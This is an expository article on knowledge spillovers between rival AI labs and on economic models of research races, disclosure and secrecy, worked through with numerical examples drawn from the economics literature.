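# Knowledge spillovers and races among AI labs

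## What passes between rival AI labs, and why it matters in a race

A knowledge spillover happens when one organisation uses knowledge that another paid to produce, without bearing its full cost. Economists have studied spillovers for more than sixty years because they affect how much research firms do. The companies that build the most capable AI models work on nearly the same problems, hire from the same small pool of researchers, read the same papers and can buy one another's products, so what one of them learns tends to reach the others. Economists disagree about whether this speeds up or slows down the race between the labs. Lawyers, scientists and the labs also disagree about when it is wrong for a lab to use what it learns from a rival.

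### The labs and what they compete for

As of December 2026, three American companies lead the field: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. All five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Outside the United States, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in Paris among the frontier labs.

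Money is the most visible prize in the race. Anthropic sold about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

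A lab that leads in fundraising can also buy what it needs to take the next lead. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing ahead of OpenAI, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the advantage as earlier access to chips, data centres and talent. Prestige matters too, partly because it helps a lab recruit.

Another prize is reaching much stronger models first, above all AI that can do AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 prospectus as implying that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Some researchers think that whoever gets there first could stay ahead for good. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in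 August and September 2025. Six of them worried that the first owner of such a system could speed up its own research faster than anyone else could catch up. If they are right, a lead of a few months is worth far more than the sales made in that time.

### Four terms and a bakery

Suppose a baker spends a year working out how to make a gluten-free loaf that rises properly. After six months, the dough rises but the loaf sinks in the oven. This is a partial result, an advance that brings the goal closer without reaching it. It earns the baker nothing yet, but it would be useful to a competitor.

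Suppose a baker starts selling a good loaf after many failed batches. The baker's head start over the other shops in town is the number of months before any of them can match it. A competitor who buys the loaf and reads the ingredients on the label can skip most of the failed batches, which is a knowledge spillover. Appropriability is how much of an innovation's value its maker can keep. It is high if nobody can work out the method from the loaf and low if the label shows it.

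AI labs differ from the bakery mainly in speed. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that TechCentral.ie cites. A company that earns most of its revenue from models under six months old has reason to care about each month of that lead.

### How knowledge gets out

Knowledge passes from one lab to another through five channels, listed here roughly in order of how much they usually carry. The order is based on judgement, not measurement.

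Labs share some knowledge deliberately, by publishing papers and releasing open weights for others to use. A good paper describes a method well enough for a competent team to repeat it. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, which let anyone run or adapt the model. A lab can release them and still keep its training data and failed attempts private. Labs differ a great deal in how much they share. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the openness of Meta and Mistral with the more closed approach of OpenAI and Anthropic.

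Products reveal less, but a lab cannot sell a model without letting customers see what it can do, and competitors can be customers. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the general point in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), writing that any productive use of information is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". With AI models the leak can be unusually direct, because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of another lab's model. This practice, called distillation, is a recurring cause of disputes between labs.

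Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to respond by holding models back. Twelve interviews contained the argument that releasing a model able to speed up AI research would help competitors. One doctoral student expected labs to keep their largest models private and sell smaller ones distilled from them. But ten interviews contained the opposite argument, that labs need revenue and investors too badly to keep their best work off the market. Field and colleagues recruited partly through personal networks, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the counts are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how common each one is.

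People who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and which details mattered. Anthropic, for example, was founded by a group of people who had left OpenAI. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that when AI staff move between firms, the productivity spillover is two to three times that from other IT staff, after adjusting for the number of workers. The estimate is not specific to frontier labs, where a single hire may know far more that a competitor wants but may also be under tighter contracts.

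Confidential material can leak or be stolen. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus warns investors about state-sponsored hackers, insiders, people who might take a job there under a false identity to reach its proprietary information, and employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing data. A prospectus lists what could happen, so these warnings are not evidence of how often it does. The ordering is also least reliable for theft, since one stolen set of model weights could transfer more than dozens of hires.

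The last channel is just the news that a lab has done something. It may come as an announcement, a leaked benchmark score or gossip. Field and colleagues heard that insiders leak milestones and that the industry has a culture of boasting about capabilities, which both make a breakthrough hard to keep secret.

Three of the 25 researchers doubted that labs could keep an advantage through secrecy at all. They mentioned staff moves, espionage and parallel discovery, in which two labs find the same thing independently. From outside, parallel discovery can look exactly like a leak, so two rivals reaching the same result within weeks of each other is weak evidence that one learned it from the other.

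### Knowing how, and knowing that it can be done

Most of these channels show a lab how a rival did something. A lab can also learn from news of a rival's success or failure whether something is possible, without learning how to do it. This is called an informational spillover.

It can be worth a lot, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability, in a lab's opinion, that present methods can solve some problem at all. Let *q* be the chance that a serious attempt succeeds if they can, *V* the value of a solution and *C* the cost of the attempt. The attempt is worth making when

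*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5, *V* is $60 million and *C* is $10 million. The expected return is $6 million, less than the cost, so the lab stays out. Then a rival announces that it has a solution but reveals nothing about its method. *p* rises to 1 and the expected return to $30 million. Even if coming second halves the value of a solution, the expected return is $15 million, which is more than the cost, so the lab starts work.

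A rival's failure is also informative, but less so. If the lab learns that an equally good rival tried and failed, *p* falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 by Bayes' rule. The lab was not going to try anyway, so its decision doesn't change. The knowledge would matter more to a lab that was about to spend the money. Unfortunately, labs have little reason to tell their rivals about failed attempts.

The two sorts of spillover can overlap. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Another inventor hears of it and starts testing chemically related metals. The second inventor has copied nothing, but knows that the property exists and roughly where else to look for it. Arrow thought that in principle the second inventor should pay something for this knowledge, as should anyone who benefits from the second inventor's discoveries, but that patent law would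 have to be impossibly elaborate to arrange it. Rumours about AI research often mix news and method in the same way. A rumour that a rival lab has solved a problem is only news, but if it adds that the lab did so by training much longer on the same data, it also reveals part of the method.

Contracts and access controls can keep a lab's methods secret for a while, but they cannot hide what a model can do once the lab starts selling it.

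### Why spillovers help and hurt

Arrow observed that knowledge costs very little to pass on and that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Once knowledge exists, its efficient price is therefore close to zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. Rewarding inventors by letting them charge for knowledge or keep it secret leaves some people without knowledge they could have used at almost no cost.

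Suppose a training method costs $100 million to discover and is worth $120 million to each of five labs. If all five work in secret, they spend $500 million discovering the same method. If every discovery spreads immediately, $100 million is enough, but each lab would rather free-ride, spending less on research because a rival's findings will reach it anyway. If the method is worth only $40 million to each lab, no lab will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $200 million to the five together, twice its cost. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of sharing, because a method is worth less to each lab when its competitors also have it.

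Knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially in basic research, which is mainly useful as an input to other people's discoveries. In the same work, he argued for letting knowledge flow, because early in a line of research nobody knows which approach is best, and each decision about the next step should draw on everything anyone has found so far.

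More research, which Arrow considered good, is not obviously so in a race that could end in catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, where a disaster at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to win. Each lab keeps the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research spending. Gan takes both the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed from an outside scenario, so only the 69 months is the model's own result, and it depends on those inputs.

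If every lab in this model published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Arrow counted the weaker incentive to do research as a loss, but here it reduces the danger. Gan points out that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. Partial openness might make things worse. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and open weights that help laggards catch up could add serious contenders without removing the prize for being first.

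Secrecy is also dangerous because it can tempt firms to cheat on an agreement to go slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such an agreement between firms whose internal progress becomes visible to others only when they deploy it. The longer the lag between progress and deployment, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival can respond. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that the lag may grow. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

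### When use becomes appropriation

Appropriation means taking the value of another's work, or the credit for it, without having the right to. People in a dispute over appropriation usually agree that something passed from one side to the other, or at least could have. They disagree about whether the taker had a right to it, which economists, courts and scientists judge by different tests.

Economists mostly use "appropriate" without implying blame, as when a firm appropriates the returns on its own research. They ask who ends up with the value, and whether the producer keeps enough of it to make the research worth funding. A spillover that greatly reduces the producer's returns may still leave society better off.

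A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the law protects it only while it stays secret. Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Because courts consider how a rival got the information, they treat one who works out a method by studying a product on open sale very differently from one who bribes an engineer, even if both learn the same thing.

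Scientists give priority to whoever established a result first, and they expect those who came later to acknowledge what they built on. Money and secrecy have little to do with this custom. A researcher can break it without breaking any law, for instance by hearing an idea in a public lecture and publishing a proof based on it without mentioning the speaker.

Suppose a researcher at one lab tells a friend at another that a certain approach to a famous problem is working, and the friend's lab then solves it first. An economist may see useful knowledge spreading, to some disadvantage of the lab that funded it. A court would ask whether the researcher had a duty to keep the work confidential, and whether the friend's lab knew that. Other scientists would check whether the resulting paper named the researcher. The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026, over whether OpenAI drew on others' unpublished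 mathematics, raises similar questions, and the two sides also disagree about what passed between them.

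## Economic models of races in which knowledge reaches rivals

Economists first modelled research races in which no knowledge leaks between firms and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Later models relax these assumptions a few at a time, which makes it easier to see the effect of leaks. The firms in these models could be drug companies or AI labs.

### One step to the finish

In the standard model a firm buys a rate of success. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year has about a 4% chance of succeeding in any given month and waits two years on average. More spending buys a higher rate, though beyond some point each extra dollar buys less than the last. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had each firm pay its whole research bill at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, had it pay year by year until somebody wins. In their version, a firm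 that has entered the race expects to earn

(*V* × *h* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*).

Here *V* is the value of the prize on the day a firm wins it, *h* is the firm's own success rate, *x* is its yearly spending, *a* is its rivals' combined success rate and *r* is the interest rate. The numerator is the firm's expected yearly gain minus its spending. Dividing by *a* + *h* multiplies this by the average length of the race, and adding *r* to the denominator accounts for later money being worth less.

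Suppose two firms race for a $32 million prize at an interest rate of 10%, and a success rate of *h* per year costs $11 million × *h*² a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, each firm chooses a rate of one success a year and spends $11 million a year. The race lasts six months on average and is worth $10 million to each firm. If the firms could agree on a rate, each would choose about a third of a success a year and spend about $1.2 million a year. The race would then last a year and a half on average and be worth $12.3 million to each. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because if one firm kept to it, the other would profit from more than doubling its rate.

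When a firm speeds up, part of its increased chance of winning comes at its rival's expense, and it has no reason to count that loss. Loury concluded that each firm invests more than is best for society and that too many firms enter. This holds if the prize equals the innovation's value to society. If the public gains far more than the winner earns, the same race could be too slow.

In Loury's model, each firm invests less when more firms join the race, because it pays the full cost up front and more competition only lowers the chance that the investment pays off. In Lee and Wilde's, each firm invests more, partly because more competition also shortens the time for which it must keep paying. In both, the first success comes sooner with more firms. The cost of a large training run looks more like Loury's lump sum and researchers' salaries look more like Lee and Wilde's running cost, so it's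 hard to say from theory alone how an AI lab would respond to one more competitor.

Both models are memoryless, meaning that a firm's past work has no effect on its present chances of success. No firm can therefore be ahead, and there are no partial results to leak to rivals.

### Two steps to the finish

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) adds a step to the race. Each of two firms must finish a first stage of research, which earns nothing by itself, before it can start the second. Each firm immediately sees when its rival finishes the first stage, but it doesn't learn how the rival did it.

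A firm in this model speeds up until a little more speed would cost as much as it is expected to bring in. The gain from a success is the difference between the firm's prospects after the success and its prospects now. The table gives these prospects for the firms in the example above, with the same $32 million prize at the end and the same costs at each of the two steps.

| Position | What the firm expects to earn | Success rate it chooses, per year |
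|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | $6.4 million | 0.52 |
| One step ahead | $17.8 million | 0.65 |
| One step behind | $2.0 million | 0.37 |
| Level, one step left | $10.0 million | 1.00 |

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. In the example, the leader stands to gain $14 million by finishing. If the follower draws level, the leader's prospects fall to $10 million, so it now stands to gain $22 million by finishing. The follower also has more to gain from its next success than it had from its last one, even though its prospects have improved.

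The effect of one firm first pulling ahead is less certain. The leader has a reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, but its rival may slow down, which would let it ease off. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. They never saw a follower speed up after falling behind, though they constructed a special case in which it would.

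Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. So in these models, a small early lead tends to grow.

A follower may also quit. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms pay a fixed cost for as long as they stay in the race, and a follower drops out if catching up would be worth less to it than the lowest cost of doing so. This is most likely when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. If progress is certain enough, a tiny lead can be decisive. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), followers give up when the leader can make sure of staying ahead, and compete hard when they have a chance to jump past it. Followers may seek such a chance. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a firm that is behind is more likely to choose a risky line of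 research over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

In all these races the firms know from the start that the problem is solvable, so news of a rival's progress cannot encourage a follower by showing that success is possible. Such news usually discourages followers.

### What a leak does to the two steps

Suppose that two firms each need two steps, that neither can change its speed, and that each completes steps at the same rate, *L* per year. One firm takes the first step and keeps it secret. The next success is equally likely to come from either firm. If it comes from the leader, the race is over. If it comes from the follower, the two are level and each has an even chance from there. The leader therefore wins with probability

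1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

With two firms working, the average wait for the next success is 1/(2*L*). Half the time there is a second wait of the same length, so the expected time to the finish is

1/(2*L*) + 1/2 × 1/(2*L*) = 3/(4*L*).

If the first step leaks as soon as the leader takes it, both firms need one more success, each wins with probability 1/2, and the expected remaining time falls to 1/(2*L). If *L* is one step a year, the time falls from nine months to six.

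This argument that leaks speed up a race assumes that the firms work just as hard on the first step as they would without the leak, but they have much less reason to. If the step stays secret, the firm that takes it first wins three times in four and its rival once in four, so being first is worth half the prize. If the step leaks, being first is worth nothing, because the step brings both firms equally close to the finish.

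How much a leak matters depends on how freely the firms can change their speed. In the example with the $32 million prize, a firm that takes the first step in secret improves its prospects by $11.4 million. If the step leaks at once, the gain is only $3.2 million, so each firm cuts its success rate on the first step from 0.52 a year to 0.14. On average, the first step then takes three and a half years instead of one, and the rest of the race takes six months instead of fourteen. The whole race takes about four years instead of a little over two.

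The leak slightly raises each firm's expected payoff at the outset, from $6.4 million to $6.8 million, because the firms spend less trying to beat one another. However, it leaves the people waiting for the invention worse off.

The leak could shorten the race if costs were different. If the cost of going faster rose steeply, for instance because only a limited number of people could do the work, the firms would run at much the same speed whatever the reward, and the result would be close to the one with fixed speeds.

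A leak also changes how a firm responds when its rival speeds up. Grossman and Shapiro showed that the firm speeds up too whenever the rival's progress makes the firm worse off, which is always the case in their race. When the first step leaks, the rival's progress on that step makes the firm better off, raising its payoff from $6.8 million to $10 million in the example. The firm therefore free-rides, slowing down when its rival speeds up.

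The problem arises because the follower gets the step for free. Suppose the leader can sell it instead. Sharing the step moves both firms to $10 million, so the follower gains $8.0 million and the leader loses $7.8 million. A price of $7.9 million leaves both slightly better off, and the leader keeps its full reward for having gone first. Grossman and Shapiro found that such a deal could benefit both firms in many of their simulations, but not all. Sharing guarantees intense competition in the final stage, which the leader might otherwise have avoided if it had finished early or its rival had given up.

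They found the same drawback in research joint ventures, in which the firms coordinate the first step, share the result and then compete. A venture avoids duplicate work, but it lowered the firms' combined profits in some simulations with high fixed costs or small prizes.

A leak can also revive competition from a follower that would have quit, because the follower no longer has to develop the missing step itself. The leader in these examples does not control the leak, unlike a lab deciding whether to publish.

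### When past work still counts

In a two-step race, work that falls just short of a step is worth nothing. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let firms build up a stock of knowledge instead. A firm's success rate is

λ × *u* + γ × *z*^ψ,

where *u* is its current effort and *z* is its stock of knowledge. The numbers λ and γ set how much present and past work each contribute, and ψ sets whether knowledge has diminishing returns (below 1), constant returns (exactly 1) or increasing returns (above 1). The stock grows with effort and shrinks as the firm forgets, for instance because people leave. If γ is zero, past work has no effect and the model turns back into a memoryless race.

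With constant or diminishing returns, the follower works harder than the leader, whereas in a two-step race the leader works harder. The leader can ease off because its earlier work keeps giving it a chance to win. With increasing returns, the follower may work less than the leader at first and then try harder once it has enough knowledge of its own.

Doraszelski could not solve the equations by hand, so he solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameter values, excluding a few percent where the numerical method did badly. With constant returns, the knowledge gap always narrowed. With increasing returns (ψ = 2), it narrowed from every starting point in 68% of cases.

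A follower that is catching up can still be likely to lose. In one of his examples, with constant returns, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that firms settle at in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more than the leader throughout but wins only about 28% of the time.

Doraszelski cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to innovate, and he thinks the evidence from industry generally fits his model better than it fits multi-stage models. He also points to the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

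Doraszelski's result assumes that past and present work simply add up, so a firm with a large enough stock of knowledge could win without doing anything more. He says that if old knowledge helped only when combined with new effort, the leader could have more reason to keep working. Some researchers told Field and colleagues that nobody might catch the first owner of an AI able to do AI research. They were imagining something like this, with strongly increasing returns as well. Whether a lead among AI labs lasts depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

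In Doraszelski's model, firms learn nothing from each other during the race, but the loser may be able to imitate the finished invention. If imitation earns nothing, both firms rush and spend too much. If the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm would rather wait while the other pays, and both spend too little. Between those extremes, firms race less intensely as imitation becomes more valuable.

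### When a rival's research lowers one's own costs

Unlike a race, much commercial research has no single winner. Each firm makes its own product somewhat cheaper, and part of the improvement reaches its competitors. The economist Michael Spence modelled this in 1984 and found that such leakage weakens each firm's reason to do research but also reduces the amount of research an industry needs to lower its costs by a given amount.

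d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out a simple version with two firms. Each firm's cost of making one unit is

*A* − *x*ᵢ − β × *x*ⱼ,

where *A* is the cost before any research, *x*ᵢ is the saving from the firm's own research and *x*ⱼ is the saving from its rival's. The spillover parameter β is the share of the rival's saving that the firm gets without paying. At 0 nothing leaks, and at 1 everything does.

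A rival's research lowers the rival's cost, which reduces the firm's sales. It also lowers the firm's own cost by a fraction β of that amount, which raises them. In this model, a dollar off the firm's own cost affects its sales twice as strongly as a dollar off the rival's, so the net effect on the firm's sales is proportional to 2β − 1. This is negative when β is below one half and positive when it is above.

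The threshold of one half follows from this. Suppose the two firms cooperate by setting their research budgets jointly to maximise combined profit, while still competing for customers. If β is below one half, each firm's research harms the other on balance, and cooperating firms take that harm into account and do less research than firms that set their budgets separately. If β is above one half, each firm's research helps the other, and cooperating firms do more.

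The next table shows the savings per unit in one example, in which customers would initially pay up to $100 more than the product costs to make. Each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, and saving *x* dollars per unit takes 2*x*² dollars of research.

| Share that leaks (β) | Own saving, competing | Own saving, cooperating | Total saving, competing | Total saving, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
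| 0 | $12.50 | $5.90 | $12.50 | $5.90 |
| 0.5 | $9.50 | $9.50 | $14.30 | $14.30 |
| 1 | $6.30 | $14.30 | $12.50 | $28.60 |

The competing firms do half as much research when everything leaks as when nothing does. But their costs end up equally low in both cases, because with full leakage each firm also uses everything the other finds. Their costs fall furthest when half of each saving leaks. So a firm's research budget can be a misleading guide to how much a spillover has slowed an industry.

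d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that even cooperating firms do less research than would be best for society, whereas Loury found that racing firms do too much. The difference comes from who gets the benefit. In the cost-cutting model, customers keep part of it through lower prices, so firms undervalue research. In Loury's race the winner gets the whole value of the invention, but some of what each firm spends only improves its odds against the others.

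The exact threshold depends on assumptions about customers and competition. In the example, firms choose how much to produce, and the market then sets the price. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) showed that the threshold is higher when firms set prices instead. In the example, cooperation also leaves β unchanged, but in practice firms that plan research together probably tell each other more.

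In a later correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected β to be higher for general, early-stage research than for work on a specific product, and higher for standardised products than for distinctive ones. If they are right, cooperation between competitors makes most sense for basic research, which is also where Arrow expected private firms to invest too little.

### Doing research in order to learn from others

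Every model so far leaves out the possibility that a firm must do its own research before it can understand what a rival has found. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that research produces both new findings and absorptive capacity, the ability to understand other people's findings. When a model includes absorptive capacity, spillovers can encourage research instead of discouraging it.

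Suppose a team would cost a lab $3 million a year and make discoveries worth $2 million. The lab would not hire it. Now suppose a rival's findings start to leak, and they would be worth $10 million to a lab that could use them all. The lab can use half of them if it has a team in the area, and none otherwise. The team is now worth $7 million, so the lab hires it. The team would still be worth hiring if its own discoveries leaked too and their value fell to $1 million.

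If the lab could use the leaked findings without a team, it would take the $10 million and hire nobody. So the effect of a spillover on research depends a good deal on how hard the leaked knowledge is to use. People need little expertise to run downloadable model weights, but a rumour about a training method may be useless to a lab that has not tried something similar. In the two-step race, a leak that helped only firms already working on the first step would give them more reason to work on it.

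The data partly support the idea. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal compared American firms' research spending with survey answers about conditions in their industries. They found that spillovers were associated with more research in two groups of industries, but did not consider this a direct test of their model. They concluded that the incentive to learn from others may sometimes outweigh the discouraging effect of spillovers on research.

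In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), Aghion and Jaravel point out that Cohen and Levinthal compare firms' research with what they would do in a world without spillovers, and that firms can do more research than they would in that world and still do less than is best for everybody.

Absorptive capacity also affects who gains from a leak. Aghion and Jaravel argue that countries near the technological frontier can use new knowledge, while those far behind may be unable to. They add that below some level of ability, more outside knowledge does not give a laggard more reason to try to catch up. If AI labs are similar, a leaked method mostly helps the leader's closest rivals, and labs far behind may fall further back.

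## Models of whether to publish or hide a partial result

In the two-step race described above, a leader that gives away its first step hurts its own prospects. Firms often publish partial results anyway, and economists have modelled several possible benefits of doing so, as well as when a firm does better by keeping its results secret.

### What a firm can gain by publishing

The most direct return from publishing a partial result is a licence fee, which could leave both firms in that race better off. Secrets are hard to sell, but a patent makes the method public while reserving the right to use it, so a firm that wants to license a partial result usually has to publish it.

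Patent law affects whether firms publish or hide partial results. *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law* (Scotchmer and Green, 1990) compares weak and strong novelty requirements, which set how far an invention must go beyond existing technology to earn a patent. Under a weak requirement, a firm can patent a small advance and earn something from it early, but the patent also helps rivals take the next step. Under a strong requirement, firms can't patent small advances, so they have less reason to reveal them.

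Scotchmer and Green also considered two rules for deciding which firm gets a patent when two apply for the same technology. Under a first-to-invent rule, a firm can keep its invention secret and still claim the patent later if it can prove that it invented the technology first. Under a first-to-file rule, it may lose the patent to a rival that applies sooner. The United States used first-to-invent when they wrote and switched to first-to-file in 2013.

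Scientific priority works much like a first-to-file patent system. A researcher who hides half of a proof while working on the other half may lose credit for both if someone else publishes first.

Publishing can also bring in outside money or work. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) describes a model by Bhattacharya and Ritter in which a firm discloses some of its knowledge to convince investors that its research is going well. It also describes a model by De Fraja in which the loser of a race still benefits somewhat from the innovation, so a firm may share knowledge to encourage its rivals to invest more. For instance, a lab that releases a software tool can use the improvements others make to it.

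A firm may also publish to make a rival give up. Baker, Lichtman and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, argued that the leader in a patent race can do this by reducing what the rival expects to earn from continuing. Gill worked out when this benefits the leader if the publication also helps the rival. In his model, the leader has a partial result whose quality, between 0 and 1, only the leader knows. Publishing it lets a follower with a worse result close part of the gap. If the leader's result is 0.7, the follower's is 0.3 and half of the gap spills over, the follower moves up to 0.5. But publishing also shows that the leader means to finish, because a firm about to abandon the project would not pay even the small cost of publishing.

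Suppose that finished products compete only weakly, development costs are moderate and spillovers are not very low. The leader then abandons a poor result without publishing it. It publishes a fairly good result to try to scare off the follower, but keeps a very good one secret because publishing would help the follower too much. Anyone who judged the leader by its publications would therefore underestimate it when it was furthest ahead.

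If development is cheap and competition is not too strong, the leader publishes nothing because no announcement will deter the follower. If competition is strong and development costs are moderate, the follower already assumes that a leader that publishes nothing is still investing, so publishing would do nothing more to deter the follower.

Gill cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Companies announced 60% of them at least six months before launch and 22% at least a year before. Some marketing researchers believe that companies such as Microsoft did this to keep rivals out. The count cannot show the motive, because an early announcement also persuades customers to wait instead of buying from someone else.

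### How the choice changes during a race

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled two firms that do not know whether the first of two stages can be solved. A firm that solves it and publishes collects a reward for that stage, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. A firm that hides the solution works on the second stage alone. If the rival solves the first stage before the leader finishes the second, the two firms share the rewards. Staying in the first stage costs money, and either firm can quit without the other noticing.

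In their numerical example, expressed here in millions of dollars and years, the first stage is worth $100 million and has an 80% chance of being solvable. If it is, each firm solves it at a rate of one a year, at a cost of $80 million a year. The second stage is worth $20 million, and each firm solves it at a rate of 0.5 a year.

A firm that solves the first stage and publishes expects to earn $110 million, the whole first reward plus an even chance at the second. If it hides the solution from a rival that will never quit, it expects only $80 million, because the rival will probably solve the first stage before the firm finishes the second. If it hides the solution from a rival that is just about to quit, it expects nearly $120 million.

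Each firm publishes a solution it finds in roughly the first five weeks, hides one it finds later, and quits after about 15 weeks if it has found nothing. Publishing late would help a discouraged rival by showing it that the problem is solvable and giving it the answer.

Competition can also make the firms give up too soon. The two firms in this example put in about 31 weeks of work between them before quitting, while a single firm would put in 36 and be more likely to solve the problem. If research cost $20 million a year instead of $80 million, the two firms together would put in slightly more work than a single firm.

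These results depend on the first stage bringing its own reward, since a leader would otherwise never have a reason to publish. Song and Zhao also mention a model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti with the opposite timing. Researchers in that model hide a result at first, because it gains value as they work on it, and publish when it is mature.

A firm may also publish after a delay. Bloch and Markowitz (1996), in *Optimal Disclosure Delay in Multistage R-and-D Competition*, studied a policy that makes partial results public some time after their discovery. They found four possible patterns:

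- One firm does all the research as a monopolist.
- One firm does the early research, and a second joins once the partial result is public.
- Both firms work while they are level, but a follower stops and waits for the leader's result to come out.
- Both firms work throughout, except when the disclosure date is close.

A follower that expects to get a result for free in a few weeks has little reason to fund the research now. A longer delay before results spread gives firms more reason to do the early research, but it can also slow the rest of the race.

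In the earlier race at fixed speeds, with each firm completing one step a year on average, a leader that has just taken the first step would have a 66% chance of winning if it disclosed its result after six months, compared with 50% if it disclosed immediately and 75% if it kept the result secret. With the six-month delay, the race would last about another eight months on average. Both the leader's chance of winning and the length of the race would be greater if the follower stopped work to wait for the disclosure.

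### Hiding a breakthrough so that a rival wastes its time

A firm may prefer secrecy even when it has a strong patent and a willing buyer. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) attributes this to how a rival responds to learning that it is behind.

In their model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish wins a fixed prize. Each can develop the product with an old technology at a rate *S*, or look for a new technology, which it discovers at a rate *D* and can then use to finish at a faster rate *F*. A firm can divide its effort between the two routes. Both firms pay a running cost until the race ends. The new route is quicker on average, even counting the time spent on discovery, but the old one is still profitable.

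Suppose that *S* is 0.2 a year, *D* is 0.4 and *F* is 1. The old route takes five years on average. The new one takes two and a half years to discover and one more to use, so a firm with no rival would choose it. A rival that might finish first makes the detour riskier. Kim and Poggi's threshold is the rate at which a rival would have to be finishing to make the two routes equally good:

*D* × *F* × (1/*S* − 1/*D* − 1/*F*) = 0.4 × 1 × (5 − 2.5 − 1) = 0.6.

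A rival that has discovered the new technology finishes at a rate of 1, which is above the threshold. A firm that sees this has a 14% chance of winning if it keeps researching and a 17% chance if it goes back to the old technology, so it abandons its research.

Kim and Poggi first solve the case in which each firm can see the other's progress and nobody can patent the new technology. If the threshold is above *F*, each firm researches until it finds the new technology, whatever its rival does. If it is below *S*, both use the old technology from the start. If it is between the two, as in the example, both research until one succeeds, and the other then switches to the old technology.

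When progress is private, a firm can only estimate the probability that its rival has the new technology. This estimate rises with time, but the rival's failure to finish limits the rise, because a rival with the technology would probably have finished by now. In the example, the estimate approaches but never passes 40%. A rival with the technology finishes at a rate of 1, so a 40% chance of facing one is like facing a rival that finishes at a rate of 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the firm keeps researching even if its rival already has the technology.

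More generally, firms with private progress research indefinitely if the threshold is above either *D* or *F*. They use the old technology if the threshold is below *S*. Otherwise, they research until their suspicion of the rival reaches a certain level, then divide their effort between the two routes.

Now suppose that firms can patent the new technology, and that the patent holder can make its rival a single take-it-or-leave-it licence offer. If progress were visible, the first firm to discover the technology would always patent it at once. When progress is private, patenting has a drawback, because the rival learns that it is behind.

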